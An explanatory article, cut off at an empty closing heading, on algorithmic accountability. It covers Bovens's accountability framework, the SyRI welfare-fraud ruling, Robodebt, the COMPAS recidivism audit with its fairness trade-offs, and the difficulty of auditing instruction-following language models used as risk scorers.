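# Algorithmic accountability research and general-purpose instruction-following AI models

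## What algorithmic accountability means, and how instruction-following models differ from decision systems

Algorithmic accountability refers to the arrangements that require those responsible for an automated system to explain it, answer questions about it and face consequences for what it does. Researchers in law, computer science and public administration developed the subject mostly during the 2010s. They focused mainly on decision systems, which are software built for one defined decision, such as whether an applicant gets a loan or whether a benefit claim looks fraudulent.

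A credit score has one task, and the lender knows what it is. A regulator can ask how well the score predicts default, and a rejected applicant at least knows which number to dispute. An instruction-following model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no fixed task. It does whatever its written instructions describe, within limits that its maker set in training. The same model can score loan applications or draft police reports if people give it different text. A regulator who wants to know whether the model is accurate or fair must therefore first specify the use and the instructions. It is far from obvious how many of the older accountability tools still work for such models.

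### Accountability as a relationship

Most of this research starts from a definition of accountability that comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens wanted to establish whether the European Union suffered from accountability deficits, but found the word too loosely defined for that purpose. Writers used it for transparency, efficiency, responsiveness and good government in general, and he compared it to a dustbin of good intentions. Accountability originally had the narrower sense of giving an account, as in 1085, when William I made the landholders of England report their possessions to his agents. The direction has since reversed, and citizens now demand an account from those who govern.

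Bovens kept the reckoning and dropped the rest. Accountability, as he defined it, is "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor is the person or organisation that has to give the account. The forum is whoever receives it: a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior, a journalist. He listed seven elements, and a relationship has to show all of them to qualify:

1. There is an actor and a forum, and some relationship between them.
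2. The actor has an obligation to come forward, whether formal or informal.
3. The actor must explain and justify, which is more than publishing or advertising.
4. The subject of the explanation is the actor's own conduct.
5. The forum can ask questions.
6. The forum can reach a judgement.
7. Consequences for the actor are possible.

A bank that only posts a web page about its responsible use of algorithms meets almost none of these, but one that must show a regulator how its credit model treated a group of applicants, and risks a fine if the answer is bad, meets all seven.

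Scholars disagreed about the seventh condition, that the actor may face consequences. Some thought that reporting, justifying and debating were enough. Bovens sided with those who wanted consequences in the definition, because without them the actor is only volunteering information. He required only that consequences be possible, so a parliament that questions a minister and then clears her has still held her to account. He also avoided the word "sanction", which would have excluded ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often obtain redress. Fines, forced resignations, vetoes and disastrous television appearances all count as consequences. The forum need not impose them itself. An audit office that finds waste can usually only report it, and parliament then presses the minister, who presses the agency.

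The same reasoning explains why transparency falls short. A forum needs information, so open records are a precondition, but publishing them doesn't make anyone responsible for examining them. Kemper and Kolkman argued in *Transparent to whom?* that disclosure about algorithms produces no accountability without a critical audience. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) criticized the public debate for focusing on how opaque algorithms are and neglecting the actors, forums and norms that still had to be established. Her criticism applies at least as strongly to instruction-following models. A company could publish every instruction it gives a model without settling who reads them or what those readers can do about them.

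Johnson also criticized Bovens's definition because it describes practices that already work, in which actor and forum agree that the actor owes an explanation. On a strict reading, a president who denies owing one would fall outside the definition and so escape the charge of defying accountability. She preferred to treat accountability as a practice that forums can create by demanding answers before the actor admits any duty to give them. That seems right about how such duties arise, but the seven elements remain useful as a checklist of what is missing, and the alternative is often no definition at all. Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal Models*, noted that most computer-science work on accountability either leaves the term undefined or borrows a dictionary definition.

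Bovens holds that a relationship either counts as accountability or does not, but that its quality is a matter of degree. He offered three standards for judging that quality. The democratic standard is whether elected bodies, and through them voters, can monitor the executive's conduct and get it to change. The constitutional standard is whether the arrangement curbs abuse of power, which requires a forum with real powers of inquiry and penalties that deter. The learning standard is whether officials receive feedback that makes them better at their work.

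An accountability arrangement can serve one purpose well and another badly. Judges who review legislation check power but also limit what an elected legislature may do. Heavy anti-corruption controls can make an agency so preoccupied with procedure that it stops learning. Similarly, a confidential test that helps a software company fix its product may be excellent for learning but give parliament no information.

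### From officials to algorithms

In *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, Wieringa (2020) applied Bovens's accountability framework to software. She collected 242 English-language articles from 2008 to 2018, identified 93 as the core of the field, and sorted them under the framework's five headings: the actor, the forum, their relationship, the content and criteria of the account, and the consequences. Few of the articles used accountability theory, so the sorting was largely her own.

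She divided actors into those who decide on a system, those who develop it and those who use it, and observed that an outside supplier makes it harder to say who should answer for the system. She used the five kinds of forum that Bovens had listed: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. She found that many authors wanted new administrative watchdogs but hardly any described what these should look like. The relationship between actor and forum proceeds through information, discussion and consequences, and any of these can be strong while the others are weak, as when a company hands over many documents but faces no questions about them.

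The longest heading, on the account itself, covers the whole life of a system: who built it and whose values went into it, why the organisation wanted it and which alternatives it rejected, whom it affects, how the builders tested it, and whether it still matches its specification years later. On consequences, Wieringa contrasted forums that hold formal power over the actor with voluntary self-regulation, which she thought risked "virtue-washing", the display of good conduct that nobody can enforce.

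The resulting definition of algorithmic accountability is "a networked account for a socio-technical algorithmic system" that follows the system through its lifecycle. "Networked" means that several actors each answer for their own part, possibly to different forums. "Socio-technical" means that the system includes the people, rules and office routines around the software as well as the code. An account can be modular, covering one aspect, or integral, covering all aspects.

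Much of this applies to instruction-following models, but two of her remarks show what sort of software researchers had in mind. She called it relatively simple to state what a system is intended to do, since most projects begin with a written specification. She also worried about lock-in, in which a program freezes one reading of a law or policy for as long as an agency runs it. The company that trains an instruction-following model cannot specify the task in full, because the customer supplies it afterwards. The customer can also rewrite the instructions in an afternoon, so lock-in matters less than how easily the instructions change. A court that wants to review a decision made in March may struggle to find out what the instructions were at the time.

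### Proofs, audits and maps

Researchers have produced three broad kinds of tools. Technical proof gives mathematical evidence that a system applied the rule its operator had announced. An algorithm audit tests a system's behaviour, or the organisation behind it, against a stated standard. Mapping, Wieringa's approach, identifies who owes an account to whom, and for which part of the system, so that evidence from a proof or an audit can be given to the people who are owed an account.

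Audits are the best-documented form of algorithmic accountability research. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) screened more than 500 papers and kept 62 that tested a real public-facing system. Of these, 25 covered search engines, 12 advertising, 8 recommendation, 5 pricing, 5 computer vision, 4 criminal justice, 2 language processing and 1 mapping.

Bandy also sorted the studies by the kind of misbehaviour the auditors were looking for. Twenty-nine were about distortion, such as search results that lean towards one party or a few news outlets. Another 21 were about discrimination, 7 about misjudgement and 5 about exploitation, such as the use of sensitive personal data to target advertisements.

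Researchers typically fed inputs to a system and compared the outputs. One of the audits Bandy reviewed ran 2,184 names through Google and found that advertisements hinting at an arrest record tended to appear beside names associated with Black people. Another tested commercial software for analysing faces and found that one product, Face++, erred on 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Researchers worked from the code in only four of the 62 studies. They seldom needed it, because everyone knew what the product was supposed to do with the input.

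Bandy quotes a definition of auditing that involves collecting outcomes from "a fixed algorithm or defined model". That assumption fits the face-analysis software better than it fits a chat model. The software did the same job for every customer, so its error rates were relevant to all of them. An auditor who tests a chat model gets results only for the instructions the auditor wrote. A bank and a police department that use the same model under their own instructions may see quite different behaviour, and the audit is at most weak evidence of what either will see.

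*Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* (2024) extended Bandy's review to October 2023, using a somewhat narrower rule that included only systems ordinary people can use directly. It covers 128 audits, including 62 of search, 39 of recommendation and one of large language models, the technology underlying today's instruction-following models. ChatGPT was only eleven months old in October 2023, so the low count for language models partly reflects how slowly journals publish. The counts still show that auditors learned their methods mostly on search and recommendation systems.

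### Who instructs the model, and who can read the instructions

Three parties shape what an instruction-following model does in a given case. The provider is the company that trains the model and usually runs it. The deployer is the organisation, such as a bank or a software firm selling to police departments, that applies the model to a particular use. The user types the request and may be an employee of the deployer.

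The provider first trains the model, giving it its general habits and refusals. When someone uses the model, it receives one long text, which normally opens with a system prompt (standing instructions from the provider or the deployer), followed by the user's message. The model generates its answer from the whole text, and the provider has trained it to give some parts more weight than others.

Providers publish documents on how models should do that weighting. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says the model should obey developers and users except in specific categories of harmful request. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide for university staff, lists the levels of authority, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer and user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the upper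 levels contain hard rules, which developers and users cannot override, and that most of the other rules are defaults, which they can. For example, a hard rule bars the model from helping with a bomb, but the model should mock a user who asks it to, despite a default against abuse. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* presents a comparable document for the Claude models and names three "principals" whose wishes the model has to reconcile: Anthropic, the "operators" who build on its service (other writers call them deployers), and the end users.

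A hard rule of this kind is a goal of training rather than a line of code, so one has to test whether the model follows it.

The parties do not all see the same layers:

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and the guidance behind it | Provider | Provider; everyone else only as far as the provider publishes it |
| System prompt of the provider's own product | Provider | Provider; the public if the provider chooses |
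| System prompt of a deployer's product | Deployer | Deployer, and potentially the provider if it runs the model; seldom the user |
| Messages | User | User and usually the deployer; potentially the provider if it runs the model |

Disclosure practices vary in the second row. According to an article in Lawfare, an online journal on law and security, Anthropic shares its system prompts while other laboratories keep theirs private, and prompts can change rapidly. The published prompts tend to be dry, such as an instruction to leave out bullet points and bold type when a user asks for plain formatting.

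A court that obtained a model's complete system prompt might still have only a small part of the written guidance behind the model. Late in 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its prompt, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. Anthropic later published the full constitution. In a post titled *Claude's new constitution*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) measured it at over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt.

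The table leaves out the person affected, such as the loan applicant or the suspect in the police report. This person typed nothing, may not know that a model was involved, and normally sees none of the layers, but often has the best reason to demand an account.

### Five questions for any case

Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, argues that accountability requires the parties to agree on who owes an account to whom, for what, and by what standard, and requires the actor to be able to give that account. He warns that accountability cannot supply the standard, because it is only a way to check conduct against principles that people have settled elsewhere. Bovens's seven elements do not include a standard, but Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, make it one of the seven features in their scheme. Combining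 these with Wieringa's headings gives five questions.

1. Who is the actor? With a bought-in credit score the candidates are the lender and the vendor. With an instruction-following model they include the provider, the deployer and the user, and often further firms in between. Choosing among them is partly a choice of causal story. Poechhacker and Kacianka discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was distracted, and draw the crash as three different causal diagrams. In one of them the driver could have changed the car's path. In another she had no influence on it, and so could not be accountable.

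2. What exactly must the actor account for? It might be the trained model, one version of a prompt, a single output, or the decision of an official who relied on that output. Evidence about one of these can be useless for another.

3. Against what standard? The law may provide one, or the deployer's announced policy, or the provider's published description of intended behaviour. Sometimes nobody set a standard before the event, and then the parties argue about that first.

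4. Which forum can see enough to judge? Legal authority over the actor does not help a court much if nobody kept the prompt. A provider may hold the records and have no authority over the official who acted on the output.

5. What consequences can follow? They run from annulment of the decision and damages through a lost contract to bad press. For Bovens it is enough that one of them is possible, whether or not the forum ever imposes it.

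## SyRI: holding a welfare-fraud system to account in the Netherlands

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) to look for fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes. The five questions are easier to answer for SyRI than for most systems, even though The Hague District Court, which ruled against it in February 2020, never saw the model. Much of what outsiders know about how SyRI worked comes from that ruling, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

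### How SyRI selected people

A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality, the tax administration or the immigration service, formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run their combined files through the system. The police and the public prosecutor could not request a project, though they could ask for its results. The request had to state the project's aim, the data each body would supply, and the indicators and risk model the alliance wanted to apply.

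The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, permits and whether a person had health insurance. The Hague District Court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that the list left out.

The files went first to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. It replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, then compared the records with the risk model. The model gave points for each indicator, with more for the less probable ones, and a score that reached a preset cut-off produced a potential hit. The foundation decoded the hits and sent them to the ministry's inspectorate, whose analysts checked them for errors and decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister then sent the requesting bodies a risk report on each remaining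 person or company. Agencies could not penalise anyone based on a risk report alone, but they could use it for up to 20 months, and it could stay in a register for two years.

The government had told parliament about a few situations that might raise suspicion, such as two benefit recipients registering at different addresses while living together, or someone having several lock-up garages and registering multiple vehicles in a short time. Otherwise it kept the indicators, the model and the data used in each project secret, arguing that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour. It announced each project in the Government Gazette, but no law required it to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed. They could find out by asking to see the register.

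### The forums that warned and the forum that voted

*Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* (Wieringa, 2023) gives the most detailed history of how SyRI came to court. Wieringa had no access to the system either, so she reconstructed the history from freedom-of-information releases, parliamentary questions, press reports and what she observed at the court hearing.

The Dutch data protection authority was the first forum to object. It had already criticised two predecessors of SyRI, one of which compared water consumption with other records to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. In 2012 the government consulted the authority on a draft law that would give SyRI a legal basis. The authority advised against it because the government had not shown that the system was proportionate or that it was the least intrusive option. It also wanted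 the government to inform people whom the system listed as potential risks. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, also gave a negative opinion and thought the draft was not specific enough. The government made some changes, but the authority still had its main objections when it reviewed the proposal again in 2013.

Neither body could block the law. Parliament could have, but both chambers passed it without debate. Several legislators later had trouble remembering they had been involved, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*.

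Serious public scrutiny of SyRI began at the end of 2016, when a coalition of civil-society groups formed to file a freedom-of-information request. The ministry released some documents but withheld the audit reports and privacy assessments that the coalition needed to judge whether the intrusion was proportionate. In March 2018 the coalition sued, having recruited two well-known writers as fellow claimants, largely because they could get onto prime-time television. The court eventually declared the writers' own claims inadmissible because neither could show a concrete connection between SyRI and their private lives, but by then they had brought the case the publicity the coalition wanted.

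The publicity renewed politicians' interest in SyRI. Members of parliament questioned the government and moved that it make the system transparent, but the state secretary refused. Meanwhile, the first project reports came out and were embarrassing. In Eindhoven, the team had to work around the system for half of its investigation, partly because of poor data, and did not use it at all for the other half. In Capelle aan den IJssel, SyRI added no insights to those from other methods, and nobody pursued its leads. Wieringa writes that the newspaper De Volkskrant reported that SyRI had not detected any fraud. DutchNews.nl (2020) describes the newspaper's finding less strongly, saying it was unclear whether the system had detected any.

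In 2019 residents of two Rotterdam neighbourhoods protested alongside a trade union, and the mayor cancelled the project there because "it went too far". Haarlem also cancelled its project, citing lack of time. Privacy First, one of the claimants, credits the lawsuit with making several municipalities stop. That is plausible for Rotterdam, though the lawsuit's effect is hard to separate from that of the protests. There is less reason to believe it of Haarlem.

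### Why secrecy counted against the state

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A government may interfere with this right only if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims, such as the country's economic wellbeing. Necessity includes proportionality, so a court must weigh the measure's purpose against how far it intrudes.

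The Hague District Court accepted much of the state's case. The claimants did not contest the state's estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud, and the court agreed that there was a pressing need to act. It did not require the state to prove beforehand that SyRI worked, so the poor results in Eindhoven and Capelle did little to help the claimants. The court also did not object to risk profiles in principle.

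The two sides disagreed about what SyRI was. The claimants described a dragnet that used deep learning, a technique in which software learns patterns from large amounts of data. The state described a simple decision tree that looked for discrepancies between existing records. The court found that it could not check the state's description because the state had disclosed neither the model nor any other information that would make this possible. The court assumed in the state's favour that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law permitted it.

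Secrecy weakened the state's justification at almost every step. The state argued that its inspectorate had validated the model and verified the indicators, but the court could not check either claim. People named in a risk report could hardly contest it without knowing what had triggered it. Those the system had cleared could not tell whether it should have processed their data at all.

The court also saw a risk of discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the model might link people to fraud based on low income or an immigrant background. The court did not find that this had happened, but it found that nobody could assess from the legislation whether the safeguards were good enough to prevent it. The inspectorate's analysts made the final selection, but this did not solve the problem because how they did so was also secret.

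The court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of other legal safeguards that might compensate for it, so the ruling does not ban secret models outright. Each participating body judged only whether its own data were necessary, and no independent party reviewed the whole combination in advance. The committee that advised the minister on projects consisted of bodies with an interest in fighting fraud. The inspectorate sat on that committee, could take part in projects, and chose the final cases. The court's reasoning suggests that an independent reviewer with access to the model and the power to refuse a project would have considerably improved the state's position, even if the public still saw nothing. The state had some reason to worry that people would game the indicators if they were published, but that worry does not justify excluding such a reviewer.

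The court ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, but left the agencies' general power to exchange data intact. It refused to order the state to disclose the risk models, pointing out that the claimants could seek them through an administrative court. It also did not order the state to destroy the data it had collected. The state had to pay €3,250.51 in legal costs. Privacy First describes the decision as an order to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis, which is broader than the actual ruling. The government did not appeal.

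### What an audit would have missed

An auditor with full access to SyRI could have measured how often its risk reports led to proven fraud, and whether it flagged immigrants more often than other residents with similar records. Those results would have been valuable, but neither the court nor Wieringa could provide them. Wieringa's study, which applies Bovens's framework, does explain how SyRI could operate for years despite criticism from two official advisers, which no test of the software would have revealed.

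She found that the forums that asked hard questions early on had little power over the government, and that parliament, which had real power, asked very few. Parliament seems to have regarded SyRI as a neutral tool for carrying out existing tasks that required no political decision. An audit could have given parliament better information, but it already had access to the advisers' warnings and did nothing with them. The coalition had even less formal power than the advisers, but it made up for this by taking the government to court and getting press coverage, which prompted members of parliament to ask the questions they had not asked when they passed the law. Her evidence is better on the order of events than on their causes, since people cited media and public pressure as reasons for Rotterdam's withdrawal only informally.

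Wieringa also noticed that the parties were often discussing different things. The coalition questioned whether the government should sort its citizens in this way at all, while the state kept answering that the technology was simple. The court could only test the legislation against the Convention, and it left others to decide what sort of system the Netherlands should want. The coalition therefore won on narrower grounds than those that had led it to sue. The judgment did not prevent the ministry from trying to create a new system, and in April 2020 the ministry announced that it wanted to learn from the case and do so.

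### Robodebt, and why these cases were tractable

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows that a simple rule can also go unchecked for years. The government used it to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, relying heavily on income averaging, which treats a person's annual income as if they had earned it evenly over the year. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the later public inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that this is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students. A student who worked all summer and claimed benefits only during term would appear to have earned money while on benefits, and so to owe a debt. A tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*,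 yet the scheme continued. The Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to demand evidence, finally obtained a full account. In *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), it found that averaging, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The country's National Anti-Corruption Commission, NACC (2026), later found serious corrupt conduct by two people, one of whom had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017. The arithmetic was easy to follow, but that was little help to the ombudsman if the answers were misleading. Hundreds of thousands of people received wrongful debt claims, and some went hungry or died by suicide, as SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The settlement gives about 125,000 claimants A$475 million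 between them, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total.

Both cases were slow, but they gave the forums something definite to judge. SyRI rested on legislation that a court could set aside, and that legislation stated the system's purpose and made a particular minister responsible for the data. Robodebt's averaging turned out to be unlawful, but the forums could compare it with a benefits statute. The scheme also had one stated purpose, to recover overpayments, and a named department had proposed it.

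The rules also stayed the same long enough for people to examine them. By the time of the Dutch hearing, the inspectorate had validated only one risk model, and the court was also concerned that the state could adjust it. Australia used the same averaging method for years, so a finding that it was unlawful applied to a huge number of debts at once. Officials who decide cases with a chat model, as happened when the American government cancelled humanities grants, can change the rule by rewriting a sentence in the prompt.

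## COMPAS: auditing a risk score by its outcomes

In the SyRI case, the court never saw the risk model and had few results to examine. The American risk score COMPAS was also partly secret, but journalists obtained thousands of scores and the later criminal records of the people scored. That was enough for an outcome audit, which compares a system's predictions with what happened afterwards and doesn't require access to the formula.

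### The Broward County audit

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it. Broward County, Florida, used the score mainly to help decide whether to release or detain people before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labelled 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

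In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published an audit of the score and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its journalists chose Broward County because it was large and Florida has strong open-records laws. They requested and received the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and looked up their criminal records by name and date of birth. The error rates below cover the 7,214 people for whom they had two years of follow-up.

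Northpointe had told ProPublica roughly which factors went into the score, such as education and employment, but not how it combined the answers to its 137 questions. The journalists could test the score without the formula because Northpointe had said in its guide that the score was meant to predict a new offence within two years. They counted a defendant as reoffending if police arrested him for a new crime in that period, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They treated both medium and high scores as a warning because, according to the guide, both attracted more interest from supervision agencies than low scores.

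| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had rated medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS had rated low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share of those rated medium or high who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

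ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. The ratio between the two groups' false positive rates was larger when only high scores counted as a warning (16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants).

Northpointe disputed this, in effect citing the third row. In both groups, about six in ten people who received a medium or high score went on to reoffend. Statisticians call this property predictive parity. On this view, a judge has no reason to read a score of 7 differently for a Black defendant than for a white one.

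ProPublica checked 400 randomly chosen cases and found that 3.75% had errors in how scores were matched to criminal records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had also applied the two-year cut-off inconsistently, which inflated the share of defendants counted as reoffending but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica and Northpointe mostly disagreed about which row of the table mattered.

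### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the rows are tied together by arithmetic. For any group and any cut-off,

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the score failed to flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flagged.

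Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the score flags 65% of them, or 325. Those 325 must make up 60% of everyone flagged, so the score also flags about 217 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 43%. In the second group the base rate is 0.4. The score flags 260 of the 400 reoffenders and, by the same reasoning, about 173 of the 600 non-reoffenders, or about 29%. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders, but a non-reoffender in the first group is about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as one in the second.

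In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A score with predictive parity therefore had to differ between the groups in at least one error rate, but the identity does not determine the size of each gap. The score missed a far larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones. If it had missed 28% in both groups, with everything else unchanged, the white false positive rate would have been about 32% instead of 23%. The difference in base rates therefore explains why there was a gap, but only part of its size.

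In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They considered three conditions. Calibration within groups requires that, of the people in each group who receive a score of 70%, about 70% reoffend. The two balance conditions require that non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that reoffenders do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate.

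This is because calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If non-reoffenders average x and reoffenders average y, then p·y + (1−p)·x = p, which rearranges to x = (1−y) × p/(1−p). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores were produced. Kleinberg and colleagues note that it applies to human decision-makers, and it also applies to a language model that scores defendants.

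Somebody therefore has to choose a standard, which should depend on what the score is for. Chouldechova shows that when a warning means a harsher penalty, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate receive a larger average penalty than those in the other group. The difference equals the added penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a warning in Broward had meant 30 more days in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would have served about six days more on average than their white counterparts. When agencies instead use scores to decide who gets support, a false positive may benefit the person.

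Equalising the errors also has drawbacks. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping predictive parity, would mean failing to flag around 70% of Black reoffenders. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity, for instance by using different cut-offs for the two groups. Judges would then have to accept that the same label meant a different risk of reoffending for each group.

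### What the audit depended on

Four conditions allowed ProPublica to settle the facts, though not the standard for judging them. COMPAS produced one output with a documented meaning. The population was known because the county provided every score from two years. Public records showed the outcomes. Finally, ProPublica treated the scores as coming from one fixed version of COMPAS, which allowed it to pool them.

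The outcomes were the weakest of the four. Arrests are an imperfect measure of offending, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the audit will overstate that group's base rate and miscount the score's errors. Detention also distorts the record, because a defendant in jail has little opportunity to be arrested again.

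Version changes caused more trouble in Chicago, where police began using a series of models in 2012 to predict who would shoot someone or be shot. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the research organisation RAND evaluated version 1, but when it published the results, the police announced that they were already using version 5. Neither RAND nor the department evaluated versions 2 to 5. By July 2018, almost 400,000 people had a score. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

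A public auditor can question officials and inspect internal records that a newsroom may not be able to obtain legally. In August 2018 the Los Angeles Police Commission ordered its inspector general to review a programme that gave people points for things like gang membership and gun arrests, and listed the highest scorers in each police area as "chronic offenders". The inspector general's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that 112 of the 637 people in the database had no points at all, apparently because some areas picked people on officers' recommendations. Of those with itemised points, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime. An outcome audit of the points would have made little sense, because the points often did not determine who was on the list. The review was closer to what Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, calls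 a process-oriented audit, which examines how an organisation manages a system rather than what the system outputs. The department, which had already suspended the programme, announced after the review that it would end it (Courthouse News, *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*).

### A language model as the risk scorer

Researchers have tested language models in much the same way as COMPAS. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) turned each Broward defendant's record into a few sentences giving sex, age, charge and prior convictions, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. It then compared the model's probability of answering yes with what the defendant had done. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) added human judgements to the comparison and found that language models alone did no better than people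 or COMPAS. Newer models may do better, but a defendant's future is hard for any person or model to predict from a few lines of text. For accountability, it matters more that the auditors could reuse the same records and calculate the same error rates.

They first had to decide what counted as the output. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models on American census data, for example by asking whether a person with given characteristics earned more than $50,000. One method offered two answers and read off the probability the model assigned to each. Another asked the model to state a probability as a number. With the two-answer method, models trained to follow instructions were overconfident. Asking for a number made their scores much better calibrated but slightly worse at ranking people. An audit of one format is therefore weak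 evidence about calibration in the other, so the auditor needs the deployer's exact question.

The prompt also has to specify the population. A conventional score takes it from the training data, but Cruz and colleagues had to state in the prompt that the people were American residents surveyed in 2018, because one set of scores cannot generally be calibrated to several different populations. The auditor then has to test on the people the deployer serves. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that unrepresentative queries can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. A court that scores every defendant can supply a representative list, as Broward did.

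When a language model does the same task as COMPAS, recorded outcomes are no harder to find. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee and Nwankwo, 2026) audited a model that predicted housing placements from real records and outreach workers' notes. Further training on such data, together with summaries of the notes, could improve accuracy and reduce the disparities in error rates. But a housing placement is itself an official's decision, so a model can predict placements with equal accuracy for every group and still repeat whatever was unfair about past ones.

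The influence of past decisions on the data becomes a bigger problem when an agency asks a language model to build the scoring tool. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models to write such tools for child welfare, healthcare and employment. The child welfare tool was meant to estimate a child's risk if the authorities did not step in, but the records included children the authorities had helped, who may look safe because of that help. Under suitable assumptions, training the tool only on cases without intervention solves this problem. When the prompt gave no hint, none of the six older models did this in child welfare or healthcare, and the five newer models did so in 23% of their child welfare responses and 2% of their healthcare responses. When the prompt described how decisions affected outcomes, the newer models nearly always got it right. An auditor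 who used the same records uncritically would repeat the mistake and might well pass the faulty tool.

Keeping the version fixed is harder, because a deployer can save its prompt but the provider may change the model behind it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a fairness audit after a year with the same model name and prompt, and found signs of change in the disparities, although no single difference was conclusive. The original answers had no record of which model produced them, so the comparison relied on the request code to identify it. The evidence is more reassuring over shorter periods. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), GPT-4o-mini made the same decision on identical complaints about 97% of the time when the researchers reran them on a later day.

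Some models also give different answers to the same input without any change of version. *Instability Floors* (2026) repeatedly gave six models identical clinical cases. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that between 2.5% and 23.7% of paired answers in those tests disagreed, depending on the model. This random variation mostly averages out of a group's error rate, so an outcome audit could find nothing wrong even if a particular defendant's label depended on which run the court used.

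Conventional scores have a milder form of this problem. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of a tool used in Catalan prisons, notes that equally accurate models often give the same person different predictions. But once an agency has picked an ordinary scoring formula, the same answers always produce the same score. An agency using a language model would have to save the score it used, along with the prompt, the model version and the settings. An auditor could then do roughly what ProPublica did.

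### A language model as an adviser

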